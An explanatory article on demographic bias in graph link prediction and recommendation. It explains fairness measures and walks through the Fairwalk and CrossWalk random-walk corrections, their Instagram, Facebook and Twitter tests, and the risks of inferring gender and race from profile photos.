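# Rebalancing graph data to reduce demographic bias in link prediction and recommendation

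## Links, groups and how unfair recommendations are measured

A graph represents a network as nodes, which stand for people or things, and edges, which join pairs of nodes. In a social network, the nodes are members and the edges are friendships. In a citation network, the nodes are papers, and an edge means that one cites the other. Link prediction takes pairs of nodes with no edge in the data and scores how likely it is that an edge is missing or will form later. A site that suggests "people you may know" computes such scores and shows each member the highest-scoring people they aren't yet connected to.

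Shops and streaming services record who bought, rated or played what. *Counterfactual Graph Augmentation for Consumer Unfairness Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) treats such records as a bipartite graph, which has two kinds of nodes, users and items, and in which every edge joins a user to an item. Recommendation then amounts to predicting missing user–item edges and giving each user a list of the *k* items with the highest scores. Because screens are small, *k* is usually between 1 and 20, according to Rampisela's *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2025).

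Fairness questions arise when the people in a graph have a sensitive attribute, such as gender, race or age, that sorts them into groups. In a friendship graph, both ends of an edge have the attribute, so every edge is either same-group or cross-group. In a user–item graph, only the users have it. Studies of link prediction therefore mostly look at which pairs a model suggests, while studies of recommenders mostly look at which users get good lists. In both settings, a suggestion that someone accepts becomes a new edge, and the next version of the model trains on it.

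### From edges to scores

Many methods for correcting bias build on node2vec (Grover and Leskovec, 2016), which turns a graph into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the nodes. It first generates random walks, paths that repeatedly step from a node to a randomly chosen neighbour. The main experiments used ten walks of length 80 from every node and embeddings of 128 numbers. Node2vec then treats each walk as a sentence and its nodes as words, and applies skip-gram, a language-processing technique that adjusts the embeddings until each node's embedding predicts well which other nodes appear near it on the walks. Nodes that often appear together get similar embeddings. Two parameters, *p* and *q*, control the walk. After a step from *t* to *v*, returning to *t* has weight 1/*p*, moving to a node that also neighbours *t* has weight 1, and moving further away has weight 1/*q*. With *p*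 = *q* = 1 on a graph without edge weights, every neighbour is equally likely. To score a pair of nodes, one combines their embeddings, for instance by multiplying them entry by entry, and uses an ordinary classifier trained to tell edges from non-edges. The embeddings depend on the graph only through the walks, so changing the walks changes both the embeddings and the predictions based on them.

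A graph neural network (GNN) computes a node's embedding from the node's features and those of its neighbours, without random walks. The features might be the words in a paper or the fields of a member's profile. Each layer replaces a node's numbers with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' numbers, transformed by learned weights, so after two layers the embedding contains information from two steps away. The graph auto-encoder in *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) scores a pair of nodes by taking the inner product of their embeddings (multiply entry by entry and add up) and squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1. Training raises this score for pairs that have an edge and lowers it for pairs that do not. To test the model, Kipf and Welling hid 10% of the edges of three citation networks, mixed them with an equal number of random unlinked pairs, and checked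 how well the scores separated the two. On the Cora network, the auto-encoder reached an AUC (defined below) of 91.0 with node features and 84.3 without, compared with 83.1 for DeepWalk, the uniform-walk predecessor of node2vec. Work on fair link prediction has largely kept this method of hiding edges and trying to recover them.

### Group size, number of links and homophily

Suppose a person has ten neighbours, eight from their own group and two from the other. An ordinary random walk picks each neighbour with probability 1/10, so its next step crosses group lines with probability 0.2. If everyone in both groups has the same eight-to-two split, the probability that the walk is in the other group is 0.32 after two steps (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) and 0.39 after three. Within a few steps, the walk therefore mostly pairs people with members of their own group, and skip-gram moves their embeddings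 closer together.

Homophily is the tendency of nodes to link within their own group. Whether the eight-to-two split shows homophily depends on how big the groups are. If this person's group makes up 80% of the network, we would expect that split from random mixing. If the group makes up half, the split shows a clear preference, and if it makes up a fifth, a very strong one. The person may also have far fewer neighbours than other people, whatever the mix. Group size, number of links and homophily are separate properties of a graph, and each can affect the predictions in its own way.

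Group size affects recommendations mainly through averages. When a model is trained to minimise its average error, the largest group contributes most to that average, and *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) points out that smaller groups with different needs may get poor service as a result. For example, with 80 majority users for every 20 minority users, a change that raises accuracy by one point for the majority and lowers it by three points for the minority still raises overall accuracy by 0.2 points.

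The number of links a node has, its degree, affects both kinds of model. On a connected friendship graph, a long uniform walk visits each node in proportion to its degree. Subramonian, Sagun and Sun (2023) derived a similar result for GNNs in *Networked Inequality*. In a common design, the score of two nodes from the same group is roughly proportional to the square root of the product of their degrees, counting only links inside the group. They illustrate this with a toy network of researchers in which men in computer science have an average of three collaborators within the field and women have 1.25. The formula gives two typical men a relative score of 3 and two typical women 1.25, so the model recommends the men more often and they gain still more collaborators. The derivation assumes that the groups are nearly cut off from each other and well connected inside. It also covers only one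 way of weighting neighbours, and a GNN that averages over them may not have the bias.

Homophily affects a GNN because the network sums over each node's neighbours. *Fairness in Graph Mining* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which two groups start with identically distributed features, but their embeddings sit in different regions after the network passes information along mostly same-group edges. Cross-group pairs then tend to get lower scores.

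The three properties also act on one another. Oliveira, Neuhäuser and Karimi (2024), in *Stronger together?*, studied a model in which the more readily minority members link to each other, the less readily they link to the majority. They asked what stronger minority homophily does to the gap in average degree between the groups, and found that the answer turns on group size alone: in a large network it hurts the minority's relative position when the minority is below 25% and helps above that, however homophilous the majority is. In a network of 1,000 people with a 20% minority, their formulas imply that raising the minority's homophily by 0.1 costs each minority member about 20 links and each majority member 10. With a 30% minority the losses are about 5 and 15. (The text of the paper describes the minority's own average as rising at 30%. By its formulas only the gap improves, and the minority's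 own average keeps falling until it is about a third of the network.)

*Visibility of minorities in social networks* (2017) finds that in homophilic networks where the groups are not completely separated, minority members have less than their proportional share of links and tend to rank lower by degree. A model that favours nodes with many links will then pass on this disadvantage, which group size and homophily created. Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* that group differences in other structural properties, such as how central people are in the network, can also affect fairness.

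### Gaps between kinds of pairs

The usual measures for link prediction compare same-group pairs with cross-group pairs. In the notation of Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026), in *k-hop Fairness*, the demographic parity gap is

$$\Delta_{DP} = \left|\,E(\hat{Y} \mid S = S') - E(\hat{Y} \mid S \neq S')\,\right|$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted score of a pair and $S$ and $S'$ are the sensitive attributes of its two ends. In words, it is the difference between the average predicted link rate of same-group pairs and that of cross-group pairs. The equal opportunity gap is the same difference computed only over pairs that really have a link ($Y = 1$):

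$$\Delta_{EO} = \left|\,E(\hat{Y} \mid S = S', Y = 1) - E(\hat{Y} \mid S \neq S', Y = 1)\,\right|$$

An invented example shows how the two can give different results. A model considers 400 candidate pairs of women and men, of which 100 are hidden true links. It recommends 120 of the 400 pairs.

| Pair type | Candidate pairs | True links | Recommended | Recommended and true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
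| woman–woman | 100 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| man–man | 100 | 40 | 50 | 36 |
| woman–man | 200 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

The model recommends 60 of the 200 same-group pairs and 60 of the 200 cross-group pairs. Both rates are 0.30, so the demographic parity gap is zero. However, it recommends 42 of the 60 true same-group links (0.70) and only 20 of the 40 true cross-group links (0.50), so the equal opportunity gap is 0.20.

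The zero also hides a difference shown in the first two rows of the table. Pairs of men are five times as likely to get a recommendation as pairs of women, but the measure averages them together as "same-group" pairs. The measure therefore depends on how the pairs are grouped. *FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) sets out three groupings, two of them taken from earlier work. The mixed grouping, used so far, compares same-group pairs with cross-group pairs. The group version counts every pair once for each of its members, so a woman–man pair counts once for women and once for men, and a pair of women counts twice for women. The subgroup version keeps every pair type separate. When there are more than two rates to compare, the gap is the largest minus the smallest.

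| Grouping | Recommendation rates in the example | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed | same-group 0.30, cross-group 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| group | women 0.20, men 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| subgroup | woman–woman 0.10, man–man 0.50, woman–man 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The spread is just as wide on real data. Spinelli and colleagues trained a standard GNN on Cora, using each paper's subject category as a stand-in for the sensitive attribute. The demographic parity gap was 53.5 percentage points with the mixed grouping, 13.6 with the group version and 88.3 with the subgroup version. The subgroup gap can never be the smallest of the three, because the other two compare averages of the pair-type rates. It is also the most fragile, because seven categories make 28 pair types, some of which must have very few test edges. For this GNN, a related error-rate gap was exactly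 100 points in all ten runs, which probably reflects the small number of edges in some pair types more than the model's behavior.

Papers sometimes use the same label for different measures. Dong and colleagues first define the demographic parity gap for links in its subgroup version and call the mixed version a relaxation, whereas Marey and colleagues use the same symbol for the mixed version. In the FairDrop paper, "EO" means equalised odds, which is the larger of two gaps, one over true links and one over non-links, so it cannot be smaller than the equal opportunity gap for the same grouping.

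Two recent papers argue that the mixed parity gap is a poor target even when everyone agrees on what it means. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2025) objects to the averaging over pair types just described. It adds that the gap does not depend on how the model orders its suggestions, so one pair type can fill the top of every list. Rank-aware measures of exposure address this. Marey and colleagues are concerned with where in the graph the new cross-group links go. A model that has to close the gap while staying accurate will predict the most likely cross-group links, which lie where the groups already mix. People in segregated parts of the network benefit little, and already well-placed members of their own group pull further ahead. Marey and colleagues propose measuring disparities separately for pairs at each distance, two steps apart, three steps apart and so on.

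That last objection seems more serious to anyone concerned with how individual people, rather than pairs, are treated. Evaluators can compute a finer grouping by pair type from the same predictions, but they can't tell from any grouping by attribute alone whether the same few well-connected people receive all the new links.

### Gaps between users, and the quality of lists

Recommender studies that compare users first need a measure of recommendation quality. The most common measure in link prediction is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen non-edge. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation, though many papers multiply the value by 100. AUC covers all test pairs, but a user sees only the first few suggestions, so recommender studies prefer measures computed on the top *k* items. Precision at *k* is the share of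 the *k* recommended items that are relevant, which in practice means they appear in the user's hidden test data. Hit rate is the share of users whose list contains at least one relevant item.

NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also rewards placing relevant items high. A relevant item at rank *r* adds 1/log₂(*r* + 1) to the list's total, which is then divided by the best possible total. Suppose a list of five contains the user's only two relevant items. If they are at ranks 1 and 4, the total is 1 + 0.43 = 1.43 out of a possible 1.63, giving an NDCG of 0.88. If they are at ranks 4 and 5, the NDCG is 0.50, although precision is 0.4 in both cases.

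Consumer fairness means that recommendation quality is equal across groups of users. *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) describes the aim as the absence of disparate impact on protected groups of consumers. *Multi-FR* (2021) measures the difference in NDCG between two groups or, with more groups, the mean difference over all pairs. If women's lists have an average NDCG of 0.30 and men's 0.35, the consumer fairness gap is 0.05. With three age groups at 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, the gap is the mean of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, or about 0.067. Some recommender papers, including *Counterfactual Graph Augmentation for Consumer Unfairness Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, call this equality of quality "demographic parity", but in link prediction the same term means equal link rates.

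Making the men's lists worse until they also score 0.30 would bring the gap to zero without helping anyone, so a gap means little without the two group averages.

All of these quality measures can also make a correction look more harmful than it is. Rampisela notes that test data are incomplete and that evaluations usually count an item without a recorded rating as irrelevant, which understates how good the recommendations are. In a social network, the same convention counts every suggested link outside the hidden edges as an error, even if the two people would have liked to be introduced. A correction that suggests more links between groups favours pairs that had fewer chances to meet, so some of the measured loss in precision may not be a loss to any user, though nobody can tell how much from hidden edges alone.

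### Equal rates, equal quality and fidelity

Parity means equal rates, while equal opportunity and consumer fairness mean equal quality. Mattos and colleagues adopt a third aim, fidelity, which means keeping the mix of recommended links close to the mix in the existing network. They want each pair type's share of the recommendations to match its share of the original edges, and they give the top ranks the most weight.

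The invented table shows how much these aims can conflict. Suppose the model may recommend exactly 100 pairs. Fidelity requires 20 pairs of women, 40 pairs of men and 40 mixed pairs, the proportions of the true links. Parity over all pair types requires 25, 25 and 50, the proportions of the candidates. A flawless model that recommends the 100 true links satisfies fidelity and equal opportunity but violates parity. If the same model must recommend 25, 25 and 50 pairs, it can find at most 85 true links, because 15 of the 40 links between men no longer fit. If it must also find the same fraction of true links in each pair type, that fraction cannot exceed 25/40, and the total falls to about 62. A better model would not remove the conflict, because it comes from the unequal numbers of true links.

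When a model makes mistakes, its recommendations can also be faithful to the network's proportions without being equally accurate for each group. In a network with twice as many links between men as between women, a model could recommend forty pairs of men, all correct, and twenty pairs of women, all wrong, and still match those proportions exactly.

If the two groups are the same size and the person with ten neighbours receives ten suggestions, fidelity to existing contacts requires two of them to cross group lines, and parity requires about five. A method that produces more cross-group suggestions will therefore look like a success on one measure and a failure on the other with the same list. Which verdict is right depends on why the split is eight to two, and the graph doesn't record that. If people in one group never got the chance to meet people in the other, fidelity preserves the exclusion.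 Equal opportunity also preserves it to a degree, because its "true" links come from the same network. If the split reflects whom people want to know, parity steers them towards contacts they will mostly turn down.

### Where a correction can act

Researchers classify corrections by when they act. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by adding or deleting edges. In-processing changes the training, typically by adding a penalty for unfairness to the loss function. Post-processing reorders the trained model's recommendations without changing the model.

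*Fairness in Recommendation* (2022) describes the practical conditions for each approach. Altered data can be used with any model, but whoever alters the data needs technical access and legal permission. Re-ranking also works with any model, because it operates on the model's output, but it usually requires the sensitive attribute when recommendations are made. A service may not have that attribute or may not be allowed to use it.

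The line between pre-processing and in-processing is blurry for graphs. Spinelli and colleagues call FairDrop a pre-processing technique, although it draws a new version of the graph in every round of training. In *k-hop Fairness*, Marey and colleagues classify two random-walk methods, Fairwalk and CrossWalk, as in-processing because they act while the model is learning its embeddings. Both methods could also be described as changing the data, since skip-gram trains on the walks and the skip-gram step itself can stay the same as in node2vec.

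## Fairwalk: giving each group an equal chance at every step of a random walk

In *Fairwalk*, Rahman, Surma and colleagues (2019) aimed to make friend recommendations fairer by changing how node2vec's random walks choose the next neighbour, while leaving the embedding step unchanged. The survey *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* (2022) lists their method among the first attempts at group fairness in graph learning, and several later papers use it as a baseline.

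### How the walk changes

Fairwalk splits the choice of the next neighbour in two. It lists the groups that occur among the current node's neighbours and picks one of those groups, each with the same probability. Then it picks a neighbour at random from within that group. If *u* is the current node and *v* is a neighbour in group *z*, the probability of stepping to *v* is

$$P(v \mid u) = \frac{1}{|Z_u|} \cdot \frac{1}{|\omega_z(u)|}$$

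where $Z_u$ is the set of groups among *u*'s neighbours and $\omega_z(u)$ is the set of *u*'s neighbours who belong to *z*.

For the person with eight same-group and two cross-group neighbours, each same-group neighbour now has probability 1/16 and each cross-group neighbour 1/4. The chance of stepping to the other group rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If everyone has the same eight-to-two split, the chance of being in the other group after two or three steps is also 0.5, compared with 0.32 and 0.39 for the ordinary walk.

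Fairwalk can also make crossing between groups less likely. For a person with eight cross-group neighbours and two from their own group, the chance of crossing falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Such people are common in small groups. If a group makes up 20% of a network and people link without regard to group, a typical member has eight of ten neighbours outside it. An ordinary walk on that network spends 20% of its steps on the minority, while Fairwalk spends about 50%, so under Fairwalk each minority member appears about four times as often as each majority member. Rahman and colleagues saw a shift in this direction in their own walks and count it as a benefit, because it gives skip-gram more data to place minority members well.

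Fairwalk can only choose among the groups present among a person's neighbours. If all ten neighbours belong to one group, the walk is unchanged. The later method *CrossWalk* (2021) tries to address this by giving more weight to edges near the border between groups. If nine neighbours belong to one group and one to another, that one neighbour receives half of all steps from the person, nine times as many as any of the others. A single acquaintance can then have a large influence on someone's embedding.

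### Instagram users in two cities

The test used Instagram data from 2016. An edge joined two users who followed each other. The London network had 53,902 users and 165,184 edges, or about six neighbours per user, and the Los Angeles network had 82,607 users and 482,305 edges, or about twelve. The sensitive attributes were gender and race, which a commercial face-analysis service, Face++, guessed from profile pictures. By its labels, women made up about 62% of users in both cities, so men were the minority the method was meant to help. Its race labels were African (21.9% of users in Los Angeles and 15.9% in London), Caucasian (72.2% and 80.7%) and Asian (5.9% and 3.4%).

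By these labels, the two networks were only mildly homophilous. In Los Angeles, 43% of friendships were between a woman and a man, compared with about 47% under random mixing. The gap was larger in London, where the figures were 39% and 47%.

Rahman and colleagues divided each city's data into five slices and trained on four, repeating this five times. They started 20 walks of 80 steps from every user and computed embeddings of 128 numbers, once with the ordinary walk and once with Fairwalk. A random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, was then trained to distinguish friends from non-friends using the two users' embeddings multiplied entry by entry. To limit the number of pairs to score, the researchers considered only the 100 non-friends whose embeddings were most similar to each user's. The system recommended the highest-scoring 20% of these candidate pairs across the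 whole city, so some users could receive many suggestions and others few or none.

### Equal rates and equal representation

Rahman and colleagues measured bias in three ways. The first is the variance of acceptance rates across pair types, where a type's acceptance rate is the number of recommended pairs of that type divided by the number of possible ones. This is close to the subgroup version of the demographic parity gap, but uses the variance instead of the largest difference. Because a suggestion goes from one user to another, showing a man to a woman and showing a woman to a man count as separate types, which makes four types for gender and nine for race. With the rates from the invented example in the previous section (0.10 for pairs of women, 0.50 for pairs of men and 0.30 for each mixed type), the variance is 0.02.

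The other two measures are versions of what the paper calls equality of representation. At the network level, the bias is the variance of the *number* of recommendations of each pair type. At the user level, it is the distance between a group's average share of users' recommendations and an equal share:

$$\text{bias}(z) = \frac{1}{|Z|} - \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \text{share}_z(u)$$

where |*Z*| is the number of groups, |*U*| the number of users, and share*_z*(*u*) the fraction of *u*'s recommendations that belong to group *z*. If men make up 40% of the average user's recommendations, the bias for men is 0.10.

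These measures can conflict. In Los Angeles, pairs of Asian users made up about 0.35% of all possible pairs and 0.96% of friendships. Equal acceptance rates would give such pairs 0.35% of the recommendations, whereas equal numbers would give them a ninth, or 11%. Lowering their share of recommendations from about 0.96% toward 0.35% would therefore make acceptance rates more equal but numbers less equal.

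Rahman and colleagues introduce equality of representation as a response to echo chambers, but its user-level version can give a perfect score to a fully segregated network. Suppose half of a network's users are women and everyone is recommended only people of their own gender. The average share of women in users' recommendations is then one half, so the measured bias is zero. The network-level version would show bias in this case, because no recommendations would pair women with men.

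### What Fairwalk changed

In both cities, Fairwalk lowered the acceptance rate of every same-gender and same-race pair type and raised the rate of every cross-group type. The variances also fell.

| Reduction compared with node2vec | Los Angeles, gender | Los Angeles, race | London, gender | London, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of acceptance rates, as reported | 61% | 68% | 91% | 61% |
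| The same, from the paper's rounded values | 64% | 71% | 82% | 61% |
| Variance of numbers of recommendations, as reported | 36% | 23% | 26% | 21% |

The 91% reduction in variance reported for gender in London doesn't match the paper's table of results, where the variance falls from 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.2 × 10⁻⁸, a reduction of 82%. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even exact values of 1.15 × 10⁻⁸ and 0.15 × 10⁻⁸ would give a reduction of only 87%. A 91% reduction would need a final value of about 0.1 × 10⁻⁸, so either the percentage or the table entry is probably wrong. The 61% reported for gender in Los Angeles is also off, but only by about a percentage point. Despite these discrepancies, the rates clearly moved closer together.

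Variances also make the improvement look larger than most other scales would, because they square the differences. An 82% fall in variance is a 57% fall in standard deviation, and the 36% fall in the bottom row is a 20% fall in standard deviation.

To make the user-level results easier to interpret, the next table converts the paper's biases into each smaller group's average share of users' existing friends and of their recommendations.

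| Group, by Face++ label | Existing friends | node2vec | Fairwalk | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, men | 39.6% | 39.7% | 43.2% | 50% |
| Los Angeles, African | 21.6% | 21.8% | 27.9% | 33.3% |
| Los Angeles, Asian | 5.8% | 6.1% | 9.9% | 33.3% |
| London, men | 40.3% | 38.8% | 40.5% | 50% |
| London, African | 15.0% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 33.3% |
| London, Asian | 3.5% | 3.5% | 5.1% | 33.3% |

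Rahman and colleagues report that Fairwalk reduced bias by an average of 32% in Los Angeles and 14% in London. Each average covers five biases, one for each gender and race label, so gender counts twice even though the values for women and men are always the same. The largest reduction was 53%, for African users in Los Angeles. For Asian users, the smallest group, bias fell by only 14% in Los Angeles and 5% in London. Their share of recommendations in Los Angeles rose by more than half, but the reduction in bias looks small because the measure compares that share with a target of one third.

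Node2vec roughly reproduced the mix of existing friendships, except for gender in London. There it reduced men's share from 40.3% to 38.8%, and Fairwalk brought it back to 40.5%, which did little more than undo node2vec's change.

A possible reason for the weaker results in London is that Fairwalk can't send a walk from a user to a group with no members among that user's neighbours. If people linked at random and everyone had the average number of neighbours, about four in five London users would have no Asian neighbour, compared with about half in Los Angeles.

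### The cost in accuracy, and later tests

Precision and recall (the share of hidden friendships that the system recommends) were lower with Fairwalk than with node2vec at every number of recommendations. Rahman and colleagues plot the curves for Los Angeles and report that London followed the same trend. The loss was larger when Fairwalk balanced race than when it balanced gender. In the abstract, they nevertheless describe the method as "still preserving the utility". They argue that the hidden friendships come from the biased growth of the network, so a lower score shows that the recommendations are no longer amplifying that bias. This may partly explain the drop, but random suggestions would also depart from the network's past growth and score even lower. Separate precision figures for same-group and cross-group pairs would have helped, since a drop among same-group pairs would be hard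 to explain as reduced bias.

Other researchers have since tested Fairwalk on public data, with mixed results. In *All of the Fairness for Edge Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Laclau, Redko and colleagues (2020) compared it with node2vec on three networks. They measured disparate impact as the predicted link rate for cross-group pairs divided by the rate for same-group pairs. A value of 1 means parity.

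| Network and sensitive attribute | AUC, node2vec | AUC, Fairwalk | Disparate impact, node2vec | Disparate impact, Fairwalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US political blogs, political leaning | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Facebook friendships, gender | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Computer science co-authors, continent | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

On the political blogs, Fairwalk doubled the ratio to 0.20 without lowering AUC, but that is still far from parity. On the Facebook network, which had almost no gender homophily, it raised the ratio by 0.03 and lowered AUC by 13 points (on a 100-point scale). It had no effect on the co-author network, which is strongly homophilous.

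*DeBayes* (2020) also finds that Fairwalk has no significant effect on a version of the co-author network. It suggests this is because the network is so sparse that many authors have co-authors from only one continent, in which case Fairwalk and node2vec take the same walks. Fairwalk therefore makes no correction for the people with the most segregated neighbourhoods, where it is most needed.

The same paper reports a test of Fairwalk on film ratings, with users' gender as the sensitive attribute. The demographic parity gap narrowed and AUC barely changed, but the equal opportunity gap widened. A classifier could also predict users' gender from the embeddings more easily than before. Mixing the walks more evidently doesn't guarantee that the embeddings contain less information about the sensitive attribute. On the political blogs, too, Laclau and colleagues could predict a blog's leaning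 from its embedding almost perfectly with either method (AUC of 0.97 with node2vec and 0.96 with Fairwalk).

### Groups guessed from photographs

Fairwalk needs a group label for every user, and in the Instagram experiment Face++ assigned the gender labels from profile pictures. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested Face++ and two competitors on portraits of members of parliament in April and May 2017. Face++ misclassified the gender of 0.7% of men and 21.3% of women. Its error rate was 6.0% for lighter-skinned women and 34.5% for darker-skinned women. Even if its error rates in the Instagram experiment were only as high as those for lighter-skinned people, about one in ten of the Los Angeles users it labelled as men would be women. Profile pictures also vary more than official portraits, which may have led to more errors. The follow-up audit *Actionable Auditing* found that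 all three companies had released new versions with fewer errors by August 2018, with the largest reduction for darker-skinned women. Rahman and colleagues do not say when they ran their queries, so they may have used a more accurate version.

They acknowledge that such tools have limitations, and kept only users whose most likely label led the second most likely by at least 20 percentage points. With two genders whose confidences add up to 100%, a confidence of 60% is enough to pass. The filter also removes people and their friendships from the network, as does the need for a visible face. In *Inferring Social Media Users' Demographics from Profile Pictures*, Face++ found identifiable people in only about 30% of some 10,000 Twitter profile pictures.

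Wrong labels can quickly weaken Fairwalk because it gives small groups of neighbours a disproportionate share of its steps. Suppose one of the eight same-group neighbours in the running example is mislabelled. Fairwalk then splits the neighbours into seven and three and sends half of its steps to the three, only two of whom belong to the other group. The true chance of crossing drops from 0.5 to 0.33. If all ten neighbours belong to the same group and one is mislabelled, half of the steps go to that neighbour and none cross. The evaluation would not reveal either problem, because it uses the same labels to count pair types.

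Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested inferred labels in a different kind of correction, which re-ranks a list to represent each group in proportion to its size. On a list of 3,251 chess players, re-ranking with inferred gender and race was much less fair than re-ranking with the reference labels, and one combination of tools did worse than no correction. In a ranking of equestrian athletes, re-ranking put Hispanic men at a disadvantage they did not have in the original list. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels unless they are extremely accurate.

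A service can instead ask its members for their demographic attributes, provided they are willing to answer and the categories fit them. It can also use perceived attributes, as Airbnb did when it studied discrimination by hosts, because hosts react to how a guest looks. Perceived attributes could also be the relevant ones for friend suggestions that come with a photo. But Face++ labels would then have to match what other users see, and the Instagram experiment didn't test this.

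### Equal shares for groups of unequal size

The other main objection is to Fairwalk's target of giving each group present the same chance, whether it makes up 6% of the network or 72%. If recommendations in Los Angeles had equal numbers of all nine pair types, each group would receive a third of them, and the average Asian user would get about twelve times as many as the average white user. It is hard to see why fairness would require that, or why the target should change when someone merges or splits race categories.

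In practice, the outcome stays far from the target. Asian users received 9.9% of recommendations in Los Angeles and 5.1% in London, which is above their share of the population but far below a third. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) ran Fairwalk on six datasets in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*. Its ranked lists stayed close to each network's own mix of pair types (a divergence of 0.02 to 0.03, where 0 is a perfect match), with precision between 0.53 and 1.00. Giving each group an equal chance at each step thus shifts recommendations towards smaller groups, but nobody directly chooses the size of the shift.

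Rahman and colleagues say that Fairwalk "can be tuned with parameters" to serve other notions of fairness, such as keeping the real-world ratio between groups. They did not test this, but it would only require picking each group with a chosen probability instead of an equal one. *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* describes a similar method called locally fair PageRank. Standard PageRank ranks nodes by how often a random walk visits them, and the locally fair version lets the user set the share of each node's steps that should go to the protected group.

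Choosing groups by population share also has a drawback. In a network with an 80% majority, a majority member with eight same-group friends out of ten would move to the other group in 20% of steps, as in an ordinary walk. A minority member with the same split would do so in 80% of steps, up from 20%, so their ties to their own group would count for much less in their embedding than under Fairwalk's equal split.

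## CrossWalk: heavier weights for edges near the border between groups

Fairwalk changes nothing for people whose neighbours all belong to their own group. Khajehnejad and colleagues argue in *CrossWalk* that it therefore fails in networks where most people are more than one step from the border between groups. Their example is a cluster of people whose only contact with other groups runs through a single member. A Fairwalk that starts elsewhere in the cluster is an ordinary random walk until it reaches that member. CrossWalk also reweights edges between two people of the same group, giving more weight to those that lead towards the border.

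### How CrossWalk sets the weights

The method first estimates how close each person is to other groups. It starts *r* ordinary random walks from person *v*, each covering *d* nodes, and calculates what share of the visits go to people outside *v*'s group:

$$m(v) = \frac{\text{visits to other groups}}{r \times d}$$

If everyone has eight same-group and two cross-group neighbours, as in the earlier example, walks of five nodes (including the start) give an *m* of about 0.27. People deep inside their group have a lower *m*. The public re-implementation *crosswalk reproduction*, by Kretschmar, Sträter and colleagues, uses 1,000 trial walks of length 5 from each person in its example.

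CrossWalk then reserves a share α of each person's steps for neighbours in other groups and leaves 1 − α for neighbours in the same group. Within each group, it weights neighbours by *m* to the power *p*. On a graph without edge weights, the probability of stepping from *v* to *u* is

$$P(u \mid v) = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,\dfrac{m(u)^p}{\sum_{z \in N_v} m(z)^p} & \text{if } u \text{ is in } v\text{'s group} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\alpha}{|R_v|}\,\dfrac{m(u)^p}{\sum_{z \in N_v^c} m(z)^p} & \text{if } u \text{ is in another group } c \end{cases}$$

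where $N_v$ is the set of *v*'s same-group neighbours, $N_v^c$ the set of neighbours in group *c*, and $R_v$ the set of other groups among the neighbours. People with only one kind of neighbour send all their steps to that kind. (This *p* has nothing to do with node2vec's parameter of the same name.)

For example, suppose a person has only two neighbours, both from their own group, with *m* values of 0.1 and 0.4. Fairwalk sends half of the steps to each. CrossWalk with *p* = 2 weights them 1 to 16 (0.1² to 0.4²), so 94% of steps go to the neighbour nearer the border. With *p* = 1, 80% would.

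A same-group neighbour whose trial walks never left the group has *m* = 0. If any other same-group neighbour has a positive *m*, the walk never steps from this person to the neighbour with *m* = 0, which in effect deletes the friendship in that direction. If every same-group neighbour has *m* = 0, the formula divides zero by zero, and *CrossWalk* gives no rule for this case. With trial walks of five nodes, it arises for anyone whose neighbours are all at least five steps from another group. The obvious repair is to keep the ordinary weights, but then CrossWalk does no more for these people than Fairwalk does. CrossWalk therefore reaches further into a group than Fairwalk, but not into its most isolated parts unless the trial walks are long.

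### Choosing the share for other groups

For anyone with both kinds of neighbours, the chance of crossing becomes α, whatever it was before. When there are two groups, α = 0.5 gives the person with two cross-group neighbours out of ten the same chance of crossing as Fairwalk does. With α = 0.1, that person's chance falls from the ordinary 20% to 10%, so the method keeps the groups further apart instead of bringing them together as intended. An appendix to *CrossWalk* makes the same point and recommends a larger α for networks with more contact between groups. In its simulations, raising *p* did not make up for too small an α.

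A single α is hard to choose when groups differ in size, because members of a small group tend to have a larger share of cross-group neighbours. The paper's two real networks are good examples. One consists of Facebook friendships among 441 Rice University students, grouped by age. The other is a sample of 3,560 Twitter users grouped by political leaning, which isn't a demographic trait but produces three groups of very different sizes. The last column below is calculated from the paper's edge counts.

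| Network | Group | Members | Share of the group's links that lead to other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice-Facebook | aged 20 | 344 | 11% |
| Rice-Facebook | aged 18–19 | 97 | 63% |
| Twitter | neutral | 2,598 | 20% |
| Twitter | liberal | 782 | 45% |
| Twitter | conservative | 180 | 76% |

Khajehnejad and colleagues used α = 0.5 for link prediction on both networks. With this setting, walks from the 20-year-olds cross the border far more often than in an ordinary walk, but those from the younger students and Twitter's conservatives cross less often. As with Fairwalk, this may be a good outcome for a minority whose own ties would otherwise count for little. But it is unexpected for a method described as pulling walks across the border.

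### Tests on students and Twitter users

For each type of link (three in the Rice network, six on Twitter), the researchers hid 10% of the edges and added an equal number of unlinked pairs. They computed embeddings with DeepWalk, Fairwalk, and CrossWalk at *p* = 2, then trained a logistic regression to tell edges from non-edges using the squared differences between two people's embeddings. Their measure of unfairness, disparity, is the variance of accuracy across link types. It is closer to equal quality than to equal rates, although they describe it as a form of demographic parity.

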